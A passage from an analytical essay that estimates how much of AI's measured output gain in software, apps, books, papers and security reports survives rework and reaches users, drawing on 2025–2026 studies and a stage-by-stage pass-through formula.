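To narrow the range, reviewers can judge a mixed sample of recently merged PRs without knowing which had already been reviewed. If they would approve the unreviewed ones 85% as often as the reviewed ones, each unreviewed PR counts as 0.85. The team's output is then equivalent to 169 reviewed PRs now (108 + 72 × 0.85), up from 98.5 before (90 + 10 × 0.85), or 1.72 times as many. If they would approve the unreviewed ones only half as often, the ratio is 1.52. Neither figure is adjusted for faults that reviewers would miss and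 that appear only after the code is in use.

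## Counting rework and hidden defects

Approved code can still need repair months later, and a count of merged changes includes the repair as if it were new work. Net output is accepted work minus the later effort to repair it. The easiest way to calculate this is to measure both in changes, treating a repair as a change that adds nothing new.

Suppose a team merges 100 changes a month and spends 20% of its time on repairs. If a repair takes as long as any other change, 80 of those changes are new work. With AI, the team merges 200 changes a month but spends 35% of its time on repairs, which leaves 130 changes of new work. Merged changes double, while new work rises by 63%. The whole gain in new work would disappear if repairs took 60% of the team's time.

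At first, net output looks better than this, because in its first month with AI the team is still repairing code from the months when it merged half as much. If those repairs take 20 changes, as before, then 180 of the 200 changes are new and net output seems to have risen by 125%. It falls to 130 changes only when faults in the newer code come to light.

### Code churn

The most common measure of rework is code churn, the share of code that people rewrite or delete soon after someone added it. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) sampled 1,560 commits from each of five coding agents and as many from people, all from PRs merged in mid-2025. It checked whether the added lines were unchanged after three days, one week and three weeks. Nearly half of the human commits kept all their added lines unchanged for three days. At every interval,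 the share of commits with all added lines unchanged was lower for each agent than for people.

The differences were small. If one human commit and one agent commit are picked at random, the chance that the human commit kept more of its lines is only 5 to 14 percentage points higher than the chance that the agent commit did. Popescu and colleagues counted changes from a PR's first commit instead of from the merge, so some of the changes may be revisions that reviewers asked for.

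Other studies of churn disagree with this one and with each other. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that named pieces of code introduced by agents lasted a median of 3 days before developers removed them, compared with 34 days for those introduced by people. *Will It Survive?* (2026) concluded that agents' code churns no more than human code overall, though it found no advantage for agents' code in the first three weeks.

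In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tested how much such results depend on the method by analyzing the same 854,139 lines of code in 88 defensible ways. When they treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses across projects found that code from the agent Devin changed sooner than human code. When they accounted for lines in the same project often changing together, only 3 did. Code from agents that developers supervise, mostly Copilot, lasted longer than human code more often than expected by chance.

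Even a reliable churn figure would be hard to interpret. Developers change code to extend it as well as to fix it, and they may leave code alone because it works, because nobody uses it or because they are afraid of breaking it. A better measure of rework counts only the changes that fix something.

### Repairs to merged code

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, counted repairs separately from other changes. They followed the lines added to 182 open-source projects from May 2025 to May 2026 and classified each commit that later changed or removed one. Agents' lines changed at about the same overall rate as human lines in the same project (11% higher, with an interval from 15% lower to 45% higher), but their repair rate was 49% higher (with an interval from 5% to 112% higher). After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human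 lines.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) reached a similar result by counting PRs instead of lines. Of 4,505 merged agent PRs, 4.5% had a verified fix within 30 days. The odds of having one were 1.62 times those of human PRs in the same projects, with an interval from 1.10 to 2.39. The rate depends heavily on what counts as a fix. Before the researchers verified the fixes, 22.9% of the agent PRs had a later PR that looked like one.

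Averages like these can hide large differences between agents. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, found that projects reverted 6.1% of Codex's PRs, 11.5% of human PRs and 14.5% of Devin's. Rework also varies with how projects review code. Xia and Miller found that where the share of PRs merged without review was 10 percentage points higher, agents' lines were later changed about 6% more often, relative to human lines. This is consistent with lighter review letting more faults through, though projects that skip review may differ in other ways.

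### Technical debt

Some problems in code never appear as repairs. One is technical debt, the accumulated effect of shortcuts that make later changes slower or more expensive. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) looked for it in 806 GitHub projects that had adopted the AI code editor Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. They dated each adoption by the first commit of a Cursor settings file and compared the projects with 1,380 similar ones that never added such a file.

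Developers in the adopting projects added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but the gain was gone after two months. Averaged over the whole period after adoption, lines added rose by 29%, while the number of commits hardly rose. The quality problems lasted longer. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30%, and a score of how hard the code is to follow rose by 42%.

Much of the rise in warnings came from having more code. After adjusting for the size of the code base, He and colleagues found no significant effect of Cursor on warnings, though complexity was still about 9% higher. In their model, doubling a project's complexity cuts the lines its developers add the next month by 39%. The paper gives 64.5% because it leaves out a minus sign. By the corrected estimate, the 42% rise in complexity would cut later output by about 22%.

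That isn't enough to explain why the early gain vanished, since the same model puts Cursor's direct effect at nearly three times as many lines. He and colleagues suspect that many developers tried Cursor, grew frustrated and stopped using it. Output remained higher in months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings, although those may have been busy months. A forecaster therefore shouldn't attribute the whole decline to technical debt.

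Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, measured how long such problems last. They ran code checkers on the files before and after 302,600 commits that carried an explicit trace of an AI tool, in 6,299 projects. The commits introduced 484,366 issues. About 89% were "code smells", patterns that make code harder to maintain without necessarily making it wrong. Of the issues the researchers tracked, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project.

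This figure can't be used to discount measured AI gains. Liu and colleagues collected only AI commits, so the figure doesn't show whether issues in human code disappear sooner. An issue can also disappear because someone deleted the feature, and issues in the newest commits had had little time to be fixed.

### Who does the extra work

A team's own count can miss the extra work AI code creates if other people maintain that code. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,755 open-source projects owned by Microsoft. When GitHub released a preview of Copilot in June 2021, it endorsed it for only five programming languages, so the researchers compared projects in those languages with projects in others.

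After the release, developers in the endorsed languages added 18% more lines and opened 4% more PRs. Getting the same number of PRs accepted took 2.4% more follow-up commits. This extra work happens before merging, so it falls outside net output as defined here, although Xu and colleagues call it technical debt. The most active quarter of contributors reviewed 6.5% more PRs and made 19% fewer commits, while the least active quarter made 43.5% more commits.

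Xu and colleagues conclude that AI shifted the maintenance burden onto experienced developers, but the sizes of the two changes don't fit this explanation well. Core contributors, who had been averaging 166 reviews and 976 commits a year, did about 11 more reviews and made about 185 fewer commits. One extra review a month is unlikely to displace 15 commits. Part of the pattern may be regression to the mean, because people selected for a busy year tend to do less the next year, and people selected for a quiet year tend to do more. The published equations have no term for this effect. The study also can't identify who used Copilot, and it covers only the earliest autocomplete.

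### An experiment that found no penalty

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI-assisted code is harder for the next person to work on. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a small Java web application, some with AI tools and some without. In the second, 75 new participants each received one of these solutions at random and had to extend it without AI. Nearly all participants were professional developers.

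Participants who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 for the others. The 37-minute difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56), and its interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. The researchers also found no significant difference in the finished code's overall quality score or test coverage.

The experiment is good evidence against a large penalty, but it can't rule out a moderate one. A delay of 38 minutes would be 22% of the median time for code written without AI. Borg and colleagues calculated that a sample of this size had only a 17% chance of detecting a small effect and a 57% chance of detecting a medium one. Some of the times are participants' own estimates, because many took breaks.

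Much of the apparent conflict with the field studies comes from measuring different things. Borg and colleagues timed how long people took to extend a program, while Xia and Miller counted how often someone had to fix code. Code can be easy to extend and still contain more bugs. In the experiment, everyone built the same feature, whereas the Cursor projects grew. If AI code is about as easy to work with as human code, a team that uses AI to build the same features sooner may have little extra work later, but a team that uses it to write far more code will have more to maintain.

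The experiment covered a single handover, but technical debt builds up over many. Xia and Miller found that when agents' share of a project's code was 10 percentage points higher at the end of one month, the odds that a commit in the next month was a repair were about 8% higher.

Neither side has much evidence on old systems. Borg and colleagues used a small application, and half of the Cursor projects were less than 18 months old and had three contributors or fewer. Results could be quite different for a bank's payment system with decades of code that other programs rely on.

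Today's models are newer than any in these studies. Borg and colleagues ran their experiment in late 2024, when participants mostly used Copilot and ChatGPT, and most projects in the Cursor study adopted the tool around then. Xia and Miller's data run to May 2026 and still show more repairs, so better models had not removed the problem by then, but developers were also giving agents larger tasks with less supervision.

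The human effort that rework takes also depends on who maintains the code. In Xia and Miller's data, nearly half of the bug fixes to agents' lines came from agents. A fix by an agent takes some reviewing time but far less of a developer's day than a fix by hand. Rahman and colleagues found that people made most of the later changes to agents' code however they counted, though their figure includes changes that weren't repairs. A team that wants to measure net output in human effort should count the hours people spend on repairs as well as the number of repairs.

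### Why short windows miss slow defects

Suppose the login repair in the notes app passes review with its fault, and customers who type capital letters in their email address still can't log in. Most of them try again in lower case. One complains after ten weeks, and a developer corrects the problem while rewriting the login page for other reasons. Nobody reverts the original change or links the correction to it, so the change still counts as a success when measured by reverts and bug fixes within 30 days.

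A defect becomes visible only after someone triggers it, notices it, reports it and traces it to its source. Faults that depend on unusual input can go untriggered for a long time. *Merged, Not Measured* checked 30 performance repairs that agents had written and projects had already merged. Only 18 delivered the promised improvement, and 14 changed how the program behaved on inputs that the tests didn't cover. Some defects stay hidden far longer than any of these studies lasted. Xu and colleagues cite Heartbleed, a flaw that entered the security software OpenSSL in 2011 and exposed passwords and credit card details for years before anyone noticed.

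Reverts are an especially narrow measure because they mostly capture failures that show up while the change is still easy to remove. Once other code depends on the change, developers usually write a fix instead. Reverts are also rare, which makes comparisons noisy. Xia and Miller estimated that reverts affected agents' lines at 1.42 times the human rate, but with an interval of 0.57 to 3.54. The flat revert rate at the company that doubled its PRs is therefore weak evidence about defects that take longer to appear.

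A longer measure would need to do several things:

- follow every change for the same length of time, ideally a year or more, so that new code doesn't look better merely because it is new
- trace each bug fix to the change that caused the bug
- separate repairs from new features and record how many hours people spent on them
- compare AI and human code from the same project and period.

Tracing bugs to the changes that introduced them is the hardest part. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research in which switching the line-comparison method alone changed the supposed origin of the bug for 6% to 13% of fixes, and a finding that a third of bug reports were misclassified. Better methods also can't remove the delay. A one-year follow-up that ends today describes code from year-old models, so a forecaster will nearly always have to use short-run data to estimate the rework and hidden defects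 from current tools.

### Figures from vendors

Companies that sell engineering analytics publish larger and more recent figures, but these are weak evidence about AI. GitClear's reports on rising churn cover millions of changed lines. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) explains that GitClear had no reliable way to identify AI-written code, so it compared the periods before and after Copilot. Like Navigara's before-and-after totals, GitClear's figures can't isolate AI's effect.

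Faros AI publishes figures on bugs and incidents from its customers' records, but those customers aren't a random sample of companies. A rise in incidents can also reflect more releases or more careful logging. Figures from either company are a reason for a team to check its own records, but they shouldn't change the size of a forecaster's deduction.

### The deduction when only short-run data exist

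A forecaster needs two numbers to turn merged output into net output. The first, r, is the share of merged changes that were repairs before the team adopted AI. The second, m, is the number of repairs that each change now needs, relative to before. Then:

net multiplier = merged multiplier × (1 − m × r) ÷ (1 − r)

For code that agents write, 1.5 is a reasonable value of m, close to Xia and Miller's 1.49 and the 1.62 in *Who Finishes the Job?*. The range should be from 1, meaning no penalty, to 2.1, the top of Xia and Miller's interval. If AI writes only half of the code, the extra repairs apply only to that half, and m falls from 1.5 to 1.25. The table shows how much to take off the merged multiplier.

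| Repairs before AI, as a share of merged changes | AI writes half the code (m = 1.25) | AI writes all the code (m = 1.5) | High estimate (m = 2.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| 20% | 6% | 13% | 28% |
| 30% | 11% | 21% | 47% |

The deduction for repairs applies to the team's whole output, so it can remove much of a small gain. Suppose 20% of a team's merged changes were repairs before AI, and the team now merges 1.25 times as many changes. Its net output is about 1.17 times its old level if AI writes half the code, and 1.09 times if AI writes all of it. If the team instead doubles its merged changes with AI writing all the code, its net output is 1.75 times its old level.

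These figures leave out faults that nobody ever finds. They rest on the assumptions that each repair takes as much effort as before and that the merged gain has settled. The Cursor projects' early surge lasted two months, so a gain measured within two months of adoption needs to be measured again later before anyone applies the table to it.

A team may be able to replace the 1.5 with its own m by comparing repairs to AI and human changes over their first few weeks. Most of the repairs will still be to come, but Xia and Miller found no clear difference between the repair ratio in the first 21 days and the ratio afterwards. Until a team has that comparison, it should use 1.5, even if its revert rate is flat.

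## Checking whether released work is used

Even after repairs are subtracted, net output includes programs that work but that nobody wants. For most software, only the owner knows how many people use it. App stores are an exception, because outsiders can see when each app was released and roughly how large its audience is.

### More apps, about the same use

Demirer and colleagues followed four stores into the spring of 2026: Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store (browser extensions) and SourceForge (an older site for desktop programs). They grouped apps by the month they first appeared and added up each group's use over its first three months. Stores remove many apps, so a list of currently available ones would miss many earlier apps and exaggerate recent growth. To avoid this, the researchers used repeated snapshots of the catalog for the three larger stores. They left out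 apps by Apple, Google, Microsoft and Samsung, which often come preinstalled.

| Store | New apps per month | Total use of new apps in their first three months | Share of new apps with a tiny audience, during 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000–50,000 from 2023 to early 2025, about 100,000 by April 2026 | About the same in 2024 and 2025 | 79% → 86% (under 10 ratings) |
| Google Play | About 42,000 in January 2025, about 60,000 by mid-2026 | About the same in 2024 and 2025 | Small rise (under 100 downloads) |
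| Chrome Web Store | About 5,000 in 2023, about 13,000 by mid-2026 | Falling, as it had been before | 18% → 31% (under 10 downloads) |

The number of new programs on SourceForge didn't accelerate, and the researchers suggest that developers there use AI less. Apple's store grew much faster than the 30% rise in releases per developer would explain, probably in part because that estimate leaves out first-time publishers.

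If the number of new apps doubles and their total use stays the same, the share of the gain that survives from release to use is zero. But this is only a before-and-after comparison. The number of new apps on Google Play had been falling for years before 2025, and use of new Chrome extensions was also declining, so total use of new apps might have dropped without AI. The totals also leave out improvements to existing apps, which are what most professional developers work on, and software that companies write for themselves.

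The measures of use are rough as well. Apple doesn't publish download numbers, so the researchers counted ratings. Google gives only ranges, such as 1,000 to 5,000 installs, so an app that grows from 1,200 installs to 4,800 stays in the same range.

### Weak products or scarce attention

Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations for the flat totals and say their data can't distinguish between them. The new apps may be weak, because AI makes it easy to publish an app that its maker hasn't tested, polished or adapted to what people want. Or the apps may be as good as earlier ones but compete for a fixed amount of attention, since search results and recommendations can show only a limited number.

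The difference matters to a forecaster because better AI tools might fix weak products, but if attention is scarce, they will only add to the competition for it.

To separate the explanations, researchers would need to know how many people saw each app as well as how many installed it. Suppose 40,000 new apps appear in a month, 1,000 people see each one, and 5% of them install it, for 50 installs per app and 2 million in total. A year later, 80,000 new apps appear in a month and the total is still 2 million, or 25 per app. The drop could come from scarce attention, with only 500 people seeing each app and 5% still installing it, or from weak products, with 1,000 people seeing each app and 2.5% installing it.

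Real stores complicate this because they rank weak apps lower, where fewer people see them. A store could avoid this by showing each app in a random sample of new apps to the same number of people, then recording how many install it and still use it a month later. If the 2026 apps did as well as the 2024 apps under equal exposure, attention would be the better explanation.

A follow-up of a year or more would show whether good apps are just slow to find users, a possibility that Demirer and colleagues raise. Records of which apps AI helped build would let researchers compare apps that the same developer made with and without it.

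### Could niche apps have helped anyway?

People can benefit from new apps even when total use stays the same. A guitar teacher who replaces a general calendar with one designed for music lessons has a better calendar but spends no more time on apps. Demirer and colleagues concluded that they had ruled this out. They reasoned that if the new apps suited people better, users would switch to them and a larger share of them would reach at least a modest audience, but that share fell.

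The share can fall while the number rises, so that argument doesn't work. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with at least 10 ratings fell from 21% to 14%. If 40,000 apps appeared in the first month and 80,000 in the last, the number with at least 10 ratings would have risen from 8,400 to 11,200. At those shares, the number rises whenever the monthly total of new apps grows by more than half. Apple's total had at least doubled by April 2026, though the apps from that month are too new to have three months of ratings. For Chrome extensions, growth of 19% would be enough.

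Ten ratings is also a high threshold for a niche app, because most users never leave one. If one user in 100 leaves a rating, an app with 900 users has nine ratings and counts as a failure. The three-month window is especially short for apps that spread by word of mouth.

The researchers used the flat totals to rule out a "long tail", meaning many small audiences that add up to a large one. This is more convincing, since a large gain of that kind would have shown up in the totals, though a small one might not have. If a month's apps collect a million ratings in total, 3,000 extra niche apps with 20 ratings each would add only 6%, which is easy to miss when the total is only roughly stable.

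The same study's introduction is more cautious, saying that the evidence "does not strongly support" a gain from better matching, which is a fairer summary. A better test would rank each month's new apps by use and check whether, for example, the 5,000th-ranked app has more users than the 5,000th did before. If it does, people have more decent new apps to choose from, regardless of how average use changed.

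### Books: lower average use and a small gain for readers

The economists Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) applied that test to ebooks on Amazon in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*. They found that the number of new titles rose from about 100,000 a month before mid-2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. They also ran an AI detector on the opening 1,000 words of 48,193 books. Almost none published before 2023 contained AI text, but more than 60% did at the peak in 2025.

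The researchers measured a book's use by its number of ratings, after checking against sales data that ratings and sales are correlated. To compare old books with new ones, they estimated how many ratings each would have six years after release. Average use fell after 2022. AI books received 61% fewer ratings than other books published in the same category and month.

In the Amazon data, books at a given percentage mark got worse, while books at a given rank got better. Both can happen when the number of books grows. If the number of new books doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 and quality doesn't change, the book at the top 10% mark is as good as before, but it is now the 200th best instead of the 100th, so readers have twice as many books of at least that standard. The top 200 books in each category and month showed no clear improvement, so AI had added many modestly popular books but no more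 hits.

Reimers and Waldfogel then estimated the consumer surplus from the AI books, which is the value readers got beyond the price they paid. Using a standard model of how people choose between products, they compared each year's new releases with and without the AI books.

| Year | AI share of new books, reached during the year | Gain in consumer surplus from AI books | AI books' share of ratings, implied by the model |
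|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 30% | 0.4% | About 1% |
| 2024 | 45% | 3.3% | About 6% |
| 2025 | Over 60% | 7.2% | About 12% |

The last column comes from working backwards through their formula, in which the gain depends almost entirely on AI books' share of the year's reading. By 2025, AI books made up more than half of new titles but received about an eighth of the ratings.

The 7.2% gain also depends on how readily readers swap one book for another. It falls to 3.2% if they see books as close substitutes, because an extra title then adds little, and rises to 9.8% if they see them as quite different. A later abstract of the study, retitled *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), omits the number and reports that surplus rose "only modestly", so the exact figure is best treated as provisional.

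Because the number of titles is two to three times what it would have been, a 7% gain means a surviving share of 6% to 10%. That is small but above zero, and a gain of this size in the app stores could have gone unnoticed. Much of the apparent difference between apps and books may come from how the researchers measured use. The app study followed each product for three months and looked at the share that reached a threshold, while the book study projected use over six years and looked at rank.

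*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) supports the general pattern with daily sales records, instead of ratings, for 14,419 self-published novels on Amazon. Novels with more than 25% AI text made up a large share of the catalog and a smaller share of sales, but they still sold on a commercial scale.

Books also offer some evidence on whether weak products or scarce attention explains the low use. Less successful authors and newcomers were more likely to use AI. AI appeared in more than 40% of the 2023–2025 books by authors who debuted after 2022, but in only about 10% of those by returning authors. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, the gap between AI and other books shrank to a little over a third of its original size, so most of the gap reflects who uses AI. The rest suggests that an author's AI books are less appealing than their other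 books, though this difference shrank between 2023 and 2025.

Books without AI text kept their readers even as the number of titles tripled. If readers were spreading their attention evenly over more books, average use of these books should have fallen too. This suggests that low use reflects weak products rather than a shortage of attention. But readers look for established authors by name, so a shortage of attention could still be affecting only newcomers.

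### Papers and the people who screen them

Amazon limits how many books an author can upload in a day but leaves most of the sorting to readers. Scientific papers face more checks. Many researchers post a paper as a preprint on a site such as arXiv, where volunteer moderators screen it, and then submit it to a journal or conference for peer review.

Monthly submissions to arXiv doubled in two years, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026 (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). The previous doubling took eight years. At that pace, arXiv would have received about 24,700 papers in September 2026, so the actual number was about 1.6 times the trend. Submissions, like pull requests opened, measure activity.

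Each submission also takes up staff and moderators' time. September's papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets, about one for every four or five papers. On October 1, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month, calling the cap a stopgap while it improves moderation. According to 闻乐 (2026) in the Chinese outlet QbitAI, arXiv complained of "thin" papers and of "salami" papers, which slice one piece of research into several. Slicing raises the number of papers just as splitting a code change raises the number of pull requests.

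The cap counts rejected papers too, because moderators have to look at them either way. Avasthi (2026) objects that the policy ties the amount of science on record to how much time volunteers have, when it should depend on how much science people are doing. She accepts that the burden on moderators is real. The bottleneck she describes is in the same place as in code review, except that arXiv responded by limiting submissions instead of reading them less carefully.

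The limit didn't stop the growth. In October arXiv received a record 42,152 papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). A cap of two a month doesn't affect people who write one paper, and coauthors may be able to take turns submitting. The record suggests that much of the growth comes from many people submitting slightly more, and that a few extremely prolific authors aren't the main cause.

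Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked at what happens to AI-assisted papers after they are posted. They searched the abstracts of 2.1 million preprints, posted up to June 2024, for signs of AI writing. After a researcher's first paper with these signs, output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% on SSRN (mainly social science), compared with similar researchers whose abstracts showed no such signs. These estimates are probably too high, because the method can only detect adoption when a researcher posts a paper, so the recorded date tends to fall in a productive period. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and don't claim that AI caused the rise.

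They also found that AI had reversed the meaning of a common sign of quality, complex writing, which they scored from the length of sentences and words. Among papers without signs of AI, those with more complex writing were more likely to have appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by the end of the study, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

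Editors and reviewers have long used careful prose as a rough guide to careful research. AI makes polished prose easy to produce, so reviewers now have to examine the research itself to judge a paper's quality. This takes longer, and AI has also increased the number of papers.

The study doesn't give a surviving share for papers, because it shows which AI-assisted papers were published but not how many more were. Output grew most, by 43% to 89%, among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, compared with 24% to 46% for those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Some of the extra papers therefore probably describe sound research that would have taken much longer to write up in a second language.

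### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The gap between what AI produces and what people have acted on is even larger in security research. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of software flaws that its AI models have found. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 entries marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026). About 4% of the total had therefore led to a recorded fix.

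That figure will rise if maintainers work through the list. Some reports were probably too recent for maintainers to have acted on, and the ledger may still list some fixed flaws as open. Some flaws are also more urgent than others, since attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, according to VulnCheck figures in Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). If maintainers repair the most dangerous flaws first, fixing 4% of the flaws could bring much more than 4% of the benefit.

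For these reports, the slowest step may be repair rather than checking. A maintainer can quickly confirm a report that includes a working attack by running the attack. Writing a repair that doesn't break the software for existing users can take much longer. The people who must write it are often volunteers with other work, and a tool that finds flaws faster doesn't give them more time for repairs.

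### Does the loss depend on the cost of checking?

Gains may shrink most where work takes the most effort to check, which could connect these cases. If so, they should shrink least where a machine does the checking.

Mathematics allows a test of whether released work is used. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, that solve or make progress on 372 problems. The model had attempted about 4,000, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code for Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). To rely on a proof that Lean has accepted, a mathematician needs only to check that the stated result matches the original problem.

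For the other 400 or so manuscripts, someone has to read the argument. OpenAI withdrew three papers a day after the release because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported that month. Lean would have rejected a proof that depended on such an error before anyone spent time on it.

Rebuilding old video games is another case where checking takes little human effort. Hobbyists reconstruct a game's source code from the finished program, which used to take teams of volunteers years, and by October 2026 they were using AI to do it. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (October 2026) explains that the work suits AI agents because a computer can automatically compare the result with the original game. An agent can therefore fail hundreds of times without taking up anyone's time. When a person does the checking, each failed attempt takes up some of that person's time, as happens with the many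 unused suggestions from AI code reviewers.

The table compares the cases by where the gain seems to disappear.

| Work | Who or what checks it before release | Loss before release | Loss between release and use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt game code | A program compares it with the original | Small | Unknown |
| Proofs with Lean code | Lean | Small | Unknown |
| Flaw reports | Maintainers, who must also write the fix | Large so far: 4% marked as fixed | Does not apply |
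| Research papers | Moderators, then peer reviewers | Unknown | Unknown |
| Books | Almost nobody | Small | Large: 6% to 10% of the gain survives |
| New apps | The stores' basic checks | Small | Very large: total use hardly changed |

The effort needed to check work explains losses before release reasonably well, but it doesn't explain why books and apps were released with little trouble and then found few users. A machine can confirm that an app runs or that a proof is correct, but not that anyone needs the app or cares about the theorem. Easier checking may move the loss to a later stage, because more correct work then competes for the same readers and users.

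The idea also fits the flaw reports poorly, since repair may delay them more than checking does. A more accurate version would be that a gain shrinks at whichever stage still needs scarce human effort, which could be judging, repairing, finding or using the work.

This comparison is weak evidence even for the narrower claim, because the fields differ in many ways besides how hard the work is to check. A fairer test would compare work of the same type with and without a machine check, and OpenAI's manuscripts make that possible. After a year or two, researchers could see whether journals had accepted a larger share of the papers with Lean code than of those without, and whether other mathematicians had built on a larger share of them. The comparison would still be imperfect if the model had produced Lean code mainly for easier problems. Researchers could solve that by choosing at random which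 of the papers without Lean code to formalize.

It is reasonable to assume that 0% to 10% of a gain in releases of consumer products nobody asked for, measured in logarithms, reaches users. The low end comes from apps and the high end from books. The range doesn't apply to bug fixes that customers requested or tools that a company's own staff are waiting for, because those already have users.

A team can measure this step by counting how many of its new features reach a set audience within the same period after release. Suppose it used to release 20 features a quarter, of which 12 were used by at least 5% of customers within three months. With AI it releases 40, and 15 of them reach that level. The number of successful features has risen by a quarter, even though the success rate has fallen from 60% to 38%. Because releases doubled, the surviving share is about 32%.

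## Calculating how much of a gain reaches the next stage

To calculate what share of a gain survives, a team needs to know the gain at both stages. A forecaster usually knows only the earlier gain and therefore needs a rule for estimating how much of it will reach the next stage. The simplest such rule comes from computer design.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a new feature takes a team ten hours: four to write the code, three to review it, two to test and package it, and one to decide what to build. If AI makes the writing four times as fast, the feature takes seven hours, so the team can build 1.43 times as many features in the same time (10 ÷ 7). If AI wrote the code instantly, the feature would still take six hours, and the team could build at most 1.67 times as many.

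Engineers call the general formula Amdahl's law:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of time spent on the part AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. In the example, p is 0.4 and s is 4. The law goes back to Amdahl (1967), who argued in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* against relying on computers with many processors, because some parts of a program can only run one step after another.

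The law assumes the mix of work stays the same. In the 1980s, engineers objected that people with more processors run bigger problems instead of finishing the same problems sooner. A team that can write code faster may likewise choose features that need more code, so AI would speed up a larger part of its work.

The law also assumes that people can spend the hours they save on whatever is left to do. That may not be true of a team in which some people write code and others review it.

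### Weak links

Economists use the term "weak links" for steps that limit the output of a whole process, however well the other steps go. Michael Kremer based his 1993 O-ring theory of economic development on this idea. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) explains that the name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because a single gasket was defective.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) applies the idea to AI. He writes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. In his model, fully automating tasks that make up a share s of spending multiplies output by at most 1 ÷ (1 − s), the same limit as in Amdahl's law. According to Balsinde's (2026) summary of a talk on this work, software is about 2% of the US economy, so an unlimited supply of today's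 software would make the country only about 2% richer.

How much a weak link limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, plenty of code can make up for a shortage of reviewers. If it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output. If it is zero, extra code adds nothing unless reviewing also increases.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses a value of 0.3 for tasks across the economy. Part of the evidence is that the share of US business income going to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computer chips have 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have grown as it became cheaper.

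### The pass-through formula

Demirer and colleagues apply the same logic to the stages of making software. At each stage, people combine the output of the stage before with their own effort, for example when they review a set of commits and turn them into a PR. The researchers hold that effort fixed and ask what happens when the earlier stage produces more:

next-stage multiplier = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

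- **A** is the multiplier at the earlier stage.
- **θ** (theta) is how strongly the next stage responds to a small gain. If θ is 0.75, 1% more commits lead to about 0.75% more PRs.
- **σ** (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between the earlier stage's output and human effort at the next stage.
- **ρ** (rho) is σ in a form that makes the formula shorter. It is negative whenever σ is below 1.

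If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with θ in place of p and A in place of s. If σ is 1, the multiplier is A^θ, so each stage keeps a fraction θ of the logarithm of the gain, however large the gain is.

Demirer and colleagues estimated θ and σ from the autocomplete results alone, because autocomplete helps people write code but does nothing at later stages. They started from the 228% gain in lines, applied the formula five times, and chose the values whose predictions came closest to the measured gains. These were about 0.75 for θ and 0.25 for σ, which makes ρ equal to −3.

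In the first step, a gain of 228% is a multiplier of 3.28, and 3.28^−3 is 0.028. Multiplying by 0.75 and adding 0.25 gives 0.271. Raising that to the power −1/3 gives 1.54, a 54% gain in files. The next step starts from 1.54 and gives a 30% gain in commits, and so on.

The table compares the results with the measured gains. The fourth column starts from an unlimited number of lines instead of 228% more.

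| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, formula | Unlimited code, formula | Sync agents, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files touched | 51% | 54% | 59% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 32% | 109% |
| PRs opened | 11% | 19% | 20% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 9% | 20% |

In this model, even unlimited code raises releases by only about 9%, because each stage also needs human effort, which soon limits output if it doesn't grow. Autocomplete had already brought developers almost to this ceiling, so going from 3.28 times as many lines to an unlimited number would add less than half a percentage point to releases.

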